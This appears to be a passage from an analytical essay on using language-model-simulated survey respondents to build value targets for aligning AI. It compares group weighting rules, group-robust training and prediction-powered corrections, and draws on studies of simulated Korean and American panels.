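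Koreans are almost evenly divided on housing support, but a model trained on the simulated share would have a preference about 27 times as strong as theirs. Converting shares to utility differences exaggerates errors near 0 and 100 percent, where simulated answers often cluster. No finite utility difference corresponds to a unanimous vote, which occurred on one of the other Korean questions.

Errors can also spread to pairs that the assembly never voted on. Suppose the real value of *x* is 0.05 below that of *y*, and *y* is 0.10 below *z*. Then *x* is 0.15 below *z*, and people would choose *x* over *z* 44 percent of the time. If the simulation wrongly puts *x* 0.15 above *y* but gets the difference between *y* and *z* right, *x* comes out 0.05 above *z*, and the model chooses *x* over *z* 52 percent of the time.

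Each outcome appeared in about 55 of the model's training pairs, with six votes on each pair, so most of the randomness in who voted averages out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs whenever the outcome appears, for example if simulated rural citizens always dislike a carbon tax more than real ones do.

### Vote shares or majority labels

Many training methods take a preferred and a rejected response for each question rather than vote shares, so a developer has to turn the vote into a majority label. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on real survey percentages from GlobalOpinionQA by marking each country's most popular option as preferred and a randomly chosen alternative as rejected.

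Majority labels remove some errors and greatly enlarge others. If a simulation estimates 90 percent support when the true figure is 56, the label is still correct, but a target based on vote shares is off by 34 points. If it estimates 56 percent when the true figure is 48, the vote share is off by 8 points, but the label is reversed. Labels are therefore riskier on close questions than on lopsided ones, because a modest change in weights can decide the majority.

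Majority labels also discard information even when the data are perfect. On the eight Korean questions, labels based on the real answers would differ from the real vote shares by 41 points on average, because they turn a 53 percent majority into 100 percent. Labels based on the simulated answers would be off by 44 points, compared with 31 for the simulated shares. Shares seem the better choice if the model should reflect how divided people are. If it only has to choose the more popular option, both methods would get the same three of the eight questions wrong.

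The training used each option's share of support, but the test of the simulated assembly compared only majorities. A model that gave an option 51 percent support would therefore get the same credit as one that gave it 99 percent.

### How much a group counts and what it thinks

A survey can show what the members of a group think, but it can't settle how much the group should count, because that is a moral question.

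A group's weight and its simulated answers are easy to confuse because changing either moves the total. Suppose a developer thinks the total understates support for farm subsidies and doubles the weight of rural people. If rural people deserve more say, the higher weight is appropriate on every question. But if the simulation underestimates their support for subsidies, the extra weight may fix that one total while also doubling the influence of their simulated answers about abortion and taxes.

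The same ambiguity appears in the mathematics of training on human feedback. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the pooled preference as a weighted sum of the groups' preferences, and describe a group's weight both as the probability that feedback comes from that group and as the group's relative importance. In ordinary training these are the same number, because a group's share of the feedback determines its influence on the result. With simulated respondents, a developer can choose any weights and has to justify them.

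Even the choice of groups is open to dispute. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) found that different groups of respondents weigh characteristics differently when judging whether an assembly is representative, so someone who cares about occupation may not accept an assembly balanced by age and sex.

### Three ways to set the weights

Weighting groups by their census shares is the obvious default. It gives every person an equal say and limits how much a badly simulated small group can distort the target values. The main objection is that a permanent minority can lose on every question, and a model used by millions of people will apply the majority's preferences everywhere.

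Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two responses they prefer. When two groups with conflicting preferences supplied equal amounts of data, the model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 percent accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority. The minority's figure was worse than guessing because the model had learned preferences that often conflicted with theirs.

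Giving every group equal weight prevents a large group from always winning, which is attractive when the groups are nations or communities that should each have a say. But the result depends on how the groups are drawn, since splitting one group in two gives its members two shares instead of one. Equal weights also magnify errors about small groups. If one of five groups makes up 2 percent of the population, it gets 20 percent of the weight, ten times its census share.

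The third approach is to serve whichever group the model currently serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues base their method on the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The method learns a separate reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. In one experiment, the minority preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent after ordinary training on data with a ten-to-one majority. The majority's preference rate was also slightly higher, at 57.5 percent compared with 55 percent.

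This is a strong result for the method, but GPT-4 played the annotators by following written descriptions of their preferences, so there was no real group whose opinions it could have gotten wrong.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. People's choices show only the differences between a group's scores for different responses. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it could stop the group from counting as worst off. The rule therefore needs a common scale for comparing groups' satisfaction, which the choices alone can't provide.

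To see how errors affect each approach, suppose a model needs a setting from 0 to 10 for how cautious it should be. Groups A, B and C make up 60, 35 and 5 percent of the population and prefer settings of 4, 5 and 6. The worst-off rule chooses the setting that minimizes the largest distance from any group's preference.

| Rule | Correct answers | C simulated at 9 | C simulated at 5 | B simulated at 6 |
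|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census shares | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.80 |
| Equal weight | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| Worst-off group | 5.00 | 6.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Exaggerating the smallest group's preference moves the target by 0.15 with census shares, 1 with equal weights and 1.5 with the worst-off rule. An error about group B moves the target most with census shares and not at all with the worst-off rule, which depends only on the two most extreme preferences. No rule is safest against every error, but the worst-off rule is especially vulnerable to exaggerated group differences, because they can make a group's preference one of the extremes.

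Some methods soften the worst-off rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the rule is the limiting case of a family of rules that a developer can adjust with a single parameter. Ramesh and colleagues also describe a way to trade worst-case performance against average performance, because considering only the worst case can be too conservative. Softening the rule makes the target less dependent on one group's simulated answers, but choosing how much to soften it is again a moral decision.

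### Group-robust training when the answers are wrong

Ramesh and colleagues applied the worst-off rule by adjusting the weights automatically during training. Their training loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's preferences. Each time the program samples from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. On real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, this moved weight toward the two countries the model predicted worst and improved the worst results. Because the prompt included the country, the model was learning separate answers for each country rather than a single compromise.

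Extra weight may fix a group's high loss if training has neglected the group, but it can't if the group's recorded answers are inconsistent. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, one group's loss is always 0.2 higher than the other's, and each round the program multiplies each group's weight by e to the power of 0.1 times its loss. The group with the higher loss has 88 percent of the total weight after 100 rounds and 98 percent after 200.

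*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrated this failure in a simple classification task with two large groups and a small minority. It flipped 20 percent of the labels in one large group and left the other two groups unchanged. A standard group-robust method then trained only on the group with the flipped labels, giving no weight to the minority it might have helped.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) explain the problem with a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One group's answer is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

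| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, variable group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, which is slightly better for the variable group and much worse for the constant one. Because most of the variable group's loss is unavoidable, Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing regret, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss any available prediction could give it. This selects 0.3. They also give an example in which minimizing the largest loss arguably works better.

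With simulated respondents, flattening can cause the reverse problem. If 60 percent of a group prefers one response, even a perfect prediction has an average loss of 0.67 on the logarithmic scale that such training commonly uses. If 95 percent of the simulated answers favor that response, the minimum loss falls to 0.20. The group then looks easy to satisfy and gets less weight, although the model is learning the wrong opinions. Using regret wouldn't reveal the error, because a developer would calculate the minimum loss from the same simulated answers.

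The most relevant evidence from language models comes from *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which tested MaxMin-RLHF on generating film reviews, with a minority that preferred positive, concise text. The trained model's reviews scored 0.673 on the minority's preferences when the minority supplied 20 percent of the data, and 0.590 when it supplied 1 percent. A model trained with the minority's true preferences scored 0.808. Giving priority to the minority therefore helped it much less when the estimate of its preferences was poor.

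Their remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data, which raised the score at 1 percent to 0.687. On math problems, it helped when the minority supplied 10 percent of the data or less, but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15 and 20 percent. It could also make different groups look too similar.

Mukherjee and colleagues show that uncertainty about a group's preferences shrinks as the number of answers grows. Their result assumes the answers come from the group itself, so a large number of simulated answers wouldn't give the same assurance.

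Wrong group labels also remove the benefit of using group information. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) used group information to raise the accuracy of film preference predictions from 71.9 to 75.7 percent. As the researchers replaced more of the group labels with random ones, the improvement disappeared and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew.

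Some methods can tolerate wrong answers under certain conditions. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows for errors mostly in one direction, but assumes that fewer than half of the labels of either kind are wrong. A simulation that reverses a group's opinion on a topic could break that assumption. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that accuracy for the worst-off group fell only slightly with up to 40 percent of labels corrupted. That method set its weights using a separate set of high-quality labels, which for simulated opinions would mean answers from real people.

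These experiments support the general claim that worst-off rules can favor groups with unreliable data. None of them used simulated members of demographic groups, so they don't show how often this would happen with personas.

### Comparing a target with real people

Newer projects differ in how much they rely on a model to supply opinions. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the recorded survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't, producing about 500,000 training examples. Because the opinions came from people, this method removes much of the risk of inventing a group's views.

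Training on one country's examples brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct closer to that country's published cultural scores, with up to 27.7 percent less error than strong alternatives. Training on these examples also worked better than training on synthetic data built from personas without survey answers. In a separate test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of responses and tended to choose the retrained model's as more typical of their country.

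These results are encouraging for countries, but they don't show whether the model represents groups within a country. Judging what is typical is also different from voting on what one wants, and the cultural scores come from middle managers. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each country they tested, so they didn't need to choose weights between countries. Training one model on the whole dataset would by default give Malaysia as much weight as India.

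*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses no human labels to obtain a group's values. It hypothesizes that a model has already learned different groups' values from its training text, and looks for each persona's most consistent set of answers. Checking for consistency helps guard against random answers, but stereotyped answers can also be perfectly consistent.

No published study appears to have trained a model on pooled persona votes and then compared those votes with real citizens' votes on the same questions. Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily for the simulated American assembly by putting a few hundred of the 2,550 test pairs to a representative sample of Americans and comparing the results by group.

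The closest comparison is a study by Jang and colleagues, though they didn't train a model on the results. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from survey records collected when the real panel was recruited, matching the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. They described each simulated citizen by age, sex, province, occupation and party. Six models then answered and debated as these citizens.

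Before any discussion, 57 percent of the real panelists who took a side wanted to resume construction. The simulated figures ranged from 29 to 89 percent. The models usually got the direction of large differences between groups right, unlike on the eight policy questions. But their estimates for individual groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

After deliberating, 59.2 percent of the real panel favored resuming. In all six simulations, a majority favored stopping, with support for resuming between 31 and 49 percent, even though all six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly. On the utility scale used above, the real vote corresponds to a preference of +0.23 for resuming, and the simulated votes to preferences between −0.02 and −0.51. Training a model on any of these simulated votes would have taught it to prefer stopping, which most of the real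 panel opposed.

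## Giving full weight to groups that are simulated badly

Suppose a developer decides that rural people should have their full share of a value target, then learns that the model simulates them badly. If the developer keeps their full weight, the target will include opinions attributed to rural people that they don't hold, but if the developer reduces it, rural people will lose influence because a language model is bad at imitating them.

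Developers can respond to this with methods that bring the group's simulated answers closer to its real ones, which reduces the response error. Other methods only move weight from one group to another.

### Changing the weights

In the earlier example, real support for a policy is 40 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. Both models simulate A correctly, but the exaggerating model puts B's support at 80 percent and the muting model puts it at 50 percent. B is 20 percent of the population, but the developer has decided on moral grounds to give it 40 percent of the weight, so the correct weighted total is 48 percent.

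| Response | Real answers | B simulated at 80% | B simulated at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep B's weight at 40% | 48% | 56% | 44% |
| Cap B's weight at 30% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Move both groups halfway to the overall mean | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Report totals for B at 20%, 40% and 50% | 44–50% | 48–60% | 42–45% |

The cap cuts the exaggerating model's error from 8 points to 4 but raises the muting model's from 4 to 5. To get a total of exactly 48 percent, B would need a weight of 20 percent with the exaggerating model and 80 percent with the muting one. A developer can't tell which way to move the weight without real answers from B. With those answers, correcting B's simulated support directly would make more sense.

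Pollsters cap weights to reduce random error, but that error is already small in a large simulation. The cap also cuts group B's influence by a quarter on every question, including the ones the model answers well.

Shrinkage leaves the weights alone and pulls each group's estimate toward the overall mean:

shrunk estimate = *k* × group's estimate + (1 − *k*) × overall mean.

Statisticians often set *k* = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of real opinion between groups and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's estimate. Suppose τ is 10 points. With a sample of 50 real people, the standard error is about 7 points and *k* is 0.67, so the estimate moves a third of the way to the mean. With 10,000 simulated people, the standard error is 0.5 points and *k* is 0.998. The formula hardly changes the simulated estimate, however wrong it is, because σ² includes only random error.

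A developer could choose a smaller *k* by hand. With *k* at one half, the totals in the table are the same as with the cap. Shrinking every group's answers toward the simulated population mean by the same *k* gives the same total as keeping the original answers and using weights of *kw* + (1 − *k*)π, where *w* is a group's chosen weight and π is its population share. B's weight becomes half of 40 plus half of 20, or 30 percent. Shrinkage has a further disadvantage for B, because it also moves B's own estimate closer to the majority's.

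Reporting totals under several weightings takes no influence away from B and shows how much the moral choice of weights matters. But the width of the range depends on how far apart the simulated groups are, not on how accurate they are. The muting model produces a reassuringly narrow range that doesn't contain the right total. The developer still has to train the model on one target, and B's simulated answers are as wrong as before.

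### Correcting the answers with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses real answers to estimate a simulation's error and then removes it. The developer simulates a large set of people and also puts the question to a random sample of them. The corrected estimate is

λ*M* + (*R* − λ*m*),

where *M* is simulated support among everyone, *R* is real support in the sample, *m* is simulated support among the same people in the sample, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the estimate relies on the model.

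Suppose a model simulates the answers of 10,000 people and predicts that 62 percent support a policy. Of these people, 100 also answer for themselves. The model predicts 64 percent support among those 100, but only 51 percent support the policy. With λ at 1, the estimate is 62 + (51 − 64) = 49 percent. With λ at 0, it is the 51 percent from the real sample, and with λ at one half, it is 50 percent.

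If the 100 people are a random sample, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, so the choice of λ affects only its precision. When there are many more simulated people than real ones, the best λ gives an estimate whose variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between people's simulated and real answers. The GPT-4.1 digital twins had a correlation of about 0.2 with real people. With that correlation, 100 real respondents plus the simulation would give as precise an estimate as about 104 real respondents alone. With a correlation of 0.5, they would match about 133.

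*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested the method with 100 real respondents per question. The researchers estimated Americans' average daily calorie intake and their average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They used four small models and four ways of simulating people, from demographic prompts to training on earlier survey answers. Without correction, the average error was between 35 and 86 percent of the true value, depending on the simulation method. Correction with the best λ reduced it to between 3 and 5 percent.

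The estimates relied mostly on the real responses, because the best λ, the weight on the simulated answers, averaged only 0.15 for calories, 0.30 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The simulations were equivalent to adding 1 to 7 respondents per 100 on average, and 14 in the best case. Fixing λ at 1 made the estimates less precise than using the human sample alone. In a separate test with 1,000 real responses, the error was lowest when the researchers used 200 to train the model and 800 for correction.

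Correction can also make a good simulation worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a 74-person pilot to correct simulations of a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. Respondents' average belief in false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. Correction moved the simplest simulation's average from 1.77 to 2.12, much closer to the survey average, but it moved a better simulation's average from 2.02 to 2.11, which was further away. All four prompted simulations ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, so the corrected averages probably reflect mostly the answers of the 74 people in the pilot.

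### One correction for everyone

A correction fitted to the whole population removes the average error, which may differ from the error in each group. Suppose a model overestimates support in group A by 10 points and simulates group B correctly. If A makes up 80 percent of the population, the average error is 8 points. Subtracting 8 from everyone leaves A 2 points too high and B 8 points too low. The total is then correct at population weights, but it becomes too low when the developer gives B more weight.

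This happened with real data in the case mentioned earlier, from *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. The error in women's calorie intake rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent, while the error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent. Errors fell for six of the seven groups the researchers checked, so a single correction often helps. But they warn that when the human sample is sparse or unrepresentative, a single correction can shift answers toward the majority's pattern and leave minorities' answers wrong.

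Work on prediction-powered inference usually presents a single correction for the full sample. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the method to an older one from survey sampling, where the simple remedy of estimating separately within subpopulations is standard practice. The paper also warns against correcting one version of a model with errors measured on another, which can easily happen when a provider updates a model without notice.

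Correcting each group separately requires answers from real members of that group. If 100 members of B answer, their average has a standard error of about 5 points. With B at 40 percent of the weight, this adds about 2 points of random error to the total, whereas the exaggerating model's uncorrected answers made the total 8 points too high. The developer can therefore give B its full weight with only a modest loss of precision, and knows roughly how large that loss is. But a national sample of 1,000 includes only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population, so the developer has to deliberately recruit more of them.

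Real answers from the whole population can help when a group's own answers are scarce. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* tested this on weekly American polls that reported results for 20 groups. On average, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for a group were as accurate as a sample of 27 of its members. Using the poll's overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as sampling 15 members of each. When the prompt included that overall result, the model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 163 members.

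Much of the gain came from adding the model's predicted difference between a group and the population to the real overall result, which alone was worth 116 members. This works when the model makes similar errors for the group and for the whole population, as it did in these polls. It would improve B's estimate only slightly in the exaggerating model. Real overall support is 44 percent and simulated overall support is 48 percent, so B's estimate would be 44 + (80 − 48) = 76 percent, still 16 points too high. The researchers advise keeping full human samples for populations underrepresented online.

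### Eight thousand simulated Koreans

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* provides the most complete test of correction by group. The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a South Korean model from LG, each answer as about 8,000 personas from NVIDIA's Korean collection. They asked whether the person used each of eight digital services, including generative AI, streaming video and social networks, and compared the results with the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey, a set of in-home interviews with 8,693 people.

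After post-stratification by sex and age, estimates for the whole population were still off by an average of 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE. Within the 14 sex-and-age groups, the average error was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE.

The signed errors also differed widely between groups. On a typical question, the errors for the most overestimated and most underestimated groups were 49.6 points apart for Gemini and 34.7 for EXAONE. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from one of those groups to the other would therefore change Gemini's response error by about 5 points. The mismatch between 19-year-old personas and younger real teenagers inflated these gaps. Without the teenage groups, the gaps were 39.5 and 31.2 points.

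The table shows signed errors in points for two of the services, leaving out teenagers.

| Service and model | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, Gemini | +1 | −3 | −11 | −40 | −64 | −40 |
| Streaming, EXAONE | −4 | −8 | −11 | −12 | −15 | +21 |
| Generative AI, Gemini | +47 | +37 | +29 | +13 | +4 | +2 |
| Generative AI, EXAONE | +28 | +27 | +28 | +19 | +13 | +10 |

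Gemini's errors fit a stereotype that digital services are for the young. EXAONE's errors depended less on age and more on the particular service. Giving people in their sixties more weight would make Gemini's streaming estimate much worse and its generative AI estimate better, so no single weight for older people suits both questions. Across all eight services, Gemini was most accurate for people aged 70 and over.

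Some of the error came from the survey's wording. The question about short videos called them an "OTT" service, a term that Koreans mostly use for subscription streaming. When the researchers replaced the term with the names of popular short-video platforms, the share of Gemini's personas who reported watching short videos rose from 32 to 77 percent. They didn't have people answer both versions, so they couldn't tell whether real respondents would have reacted as strongly.

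To correct the simulation, the researchers estimated its errors from a random 30 percent of the real respondents (2,598 people) and tested the corrected results on the other 70 percent. They repeated this 200 times. Subtracting one average error per service reduced EXAONE's group error from 15.1 to 8.4 points, but Gemini's only from 18.3 to 14.2, because its errors depended so much on age. Letting the correction vary with age and sex reduced the error to 4.4 points for EXAONE and 4.9 for Gemini.

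This is a large improvement, but the corrected simulation was still less accurate than the data used to correct it. Using the 2,598 people's answers directly gave an error of only 3.6 points. The next table shows that the simulation was more useful when there were fewer real respondents. For the last column, the researchers shrank each group's average in the real data toward the pattern by age and sex in that data.

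| Real respondents | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE | Real answers alone | Real answers with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| About 430 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| About 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Shrinkage does well here because it reduces the random error in real samples. The corrected simulation beat shrinkage by at most 2.3 points, when there were only about 80 respondents, or six per group. Simulating 8,000 people with Gemini cost only about $25, so a small gain might still be worthwhile.

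Without correction, the simulation was less accurate than assuming that all groups are the same. Giving every group the real national average produced an error of 11.6 points, well below the simulation's 18.3 and 15.1. A group that a model simulates this badly would be better represented by the national average than by its own simulated members, although using the average erases whatever is distinctive about the group.

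The correction also didn't carry over well to the next year. When the researchers applied corrections learned in 2024 to simulated answers for 2025, the errors were 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE, compared with 6.7 points from reusing the real 2024 figures. For groups with no real respondents, both corrected simulations beat a statistical model fitted to the other groups, but only EXAONE kept this advantage once the researchers excluded the teenagers.

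These questions are about behaviour in one country. Digital habits change faster than most values, so a correction for attitudes to abortion might last longer than one for chatbot use. For any survey, though, anyone who sells a corrected simulation should report how it compares with using the real answers directly.

### Deciding whom to ask about what

Because real answers are expensive, it matters how they are divided among questions. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) define a question's rectification difficulty, *A*, as the variance that remains after making the best use of the simulated answers. With *n* real respondents, the corrected estimate has a variance of about *A*/*n*. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the best number of respondents for each is proportional to √*A*.

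Suppose a developer can collect a total of 1,000 responses across two questions with difficulties of 0.24 and 0.06. The square roots of the difficulties are in a ratio of two to one, so the harder question should get 667 responses and the easier one 333. The sum of the two variances is then 10 percent lower than with 500 responses each.

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much its simulated answers can improve an estimate based on real ones. If a model overestimates everyone's support for a policy by 30 points but correctly predicts who is more likely to support it, a small sample of real answers can remove most of the error. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't reduce the estimate's variance at all, even if its average is accurate.

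Researchers can't know how difficult a new question is before asking it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a statistical model to predict difficulty from the wording, using earlier questions with both real and simulated answers. Their method reduced the average squared error by 11.4 percent on behavioural economics questions and 10.5 percent on a 2024 election survey, compared with using the same number of respondents for each question and no simulation. Most of the reduction came from moving respondents between questions. Adding simulations while keeping the samples equal reduced the error by only 3.6 and 1.5 percent, respectively. The best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 behavioural questions and 40 of the 133 election questions.

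Ye and Yoganarasimhan don't allocate respondents between groups, but the same mathematics applies to that problem. If a group has weight *w* in a total, it contributes *w*²*A*/*n* to the variance, so its number of respondents should be proportional to *w*√*A*. A developer who doubles B's weight should therefore roughly double B's share of the interviews.

### Interviewing people before simulating them

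A more ambitious way to improve the answers is to give the model much better information about real members of each group. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each person.

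With only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4 percent of people's answers to General Social Survey questions, barely better than the 59.3 percent from always choosing the most common answer. It matched 69.4 percent with the interviews, and 72.8 percent with both the interviews and other survey answers. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. The richer information also cut the average error in the group's mean answers from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations and made the model's answers less uniform.

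It also made the simulations more equal in some respects. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-simulated groups.

| Characteristic | Demographics only | Interviews and surveys | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column matters because members of some groups change their answers more, which makes those groups harder to predict. By that standard, the remaining gaps are about as large as expected. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and using interviews without surveys widened the gap by race by 1.8 points.

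This is one of the few methods that clearly improve the simulated answers themselves, and unlike a correction it doesn't need real answers to each new question. But it still depends on recruiting the right people. Park and colleagues intended people without a high school degree to make up 10.6 percent of the sample, but they made up only 2.3 percent, or about 24 people. Restoring the group's intended share would mean counting each of them 4.6 times, so the study would again rely heavily on a few people.

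Park and colleagues caution that accurate answers from simulated individuals don't guarantee an accurate picture of a population, and that their findings don't establish that simulations can or should replace people. The caution is more notable because several of them have a financial interest in Simile, a startup that sells AI twins of consumers.

### Whether to use simulated answers at all

Researchers who have seen much of this evidence still disagree about what simulated answers should be used for. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) defends using them to supplement surveys. In this approach, a random sample of real people defines the population and is used to correct the model's errors, while the model only adds precision. This position is the easiest to defend statistically, although the added precision has usually been small.

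Combining real and simulated answers is most attractive when there are too many questions to ask enough people about each one. The simulated American assembly voted on 12,746 pairs of outcomes, and getting 100 real answers for each pair would mean collecting about 1.3 million. A developer could instead ask a few people about every pair and combine their answers with the model's. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* supports this approach. Asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's was as accurate as asking 81 people per question, while asking 100 people half of the questions and simulating the rest was as accurate as asking 72.

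*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* concludes that the value of such panels is diagnostic. A developer could compare simulated and real answers to find out which groups a model misjudges, and then interview more people from those groups. Da Silva and colleagues likewise recommend checking which aspect of a population an intervention improves, because average accuracy can improve while the differences between groups remain wrong. A developer who used simulations this way would learn about the model from a bad simulation of rural people, but would give that simulation no weight in the target.

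Developers can also use simulated people to generate arguments. A developer might ask a model why a farmer would oppose a carbon tax, then show its list of reasons to real farmers, who can say which ones they share and which are missing. Farmers can judge an argument by reading it, which they can't do with an estimate that 62 percent of farmers oppose the tax. Park and colleagues see a similar role for simulations in exploring questions and study designs before collecting more human data. The main risk is that the model's arguments will sound like an outsider's idea of a farmer and shape the discussion before any farmer has spoken.

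Pew Research Center takes the strictest position on polling. In *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on methods, says that Pew doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion. One argument for applying the same rule to decisions about values is that no election will ever test whether a value target is accurate. The other is about consent. A group that nobody asked has reason to object even to a target that matches its opinions, because its members had no chance to change their minds or refuse.

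Surveys leave people out too, and a developer who asks nobody still ends up with a model that has some values. Supporters of simulation can point to both facts, which are good reasons to ask more people but weak reasons to use uncorrected simulation, since it gives absent groups a share of the weight without any say. The objection about consent is much weaker when real members of every group answer and the simulation only makes their answers slightly more precise. But for a few important questions, a developer who has already found those people could skip the simulation and lose very little.
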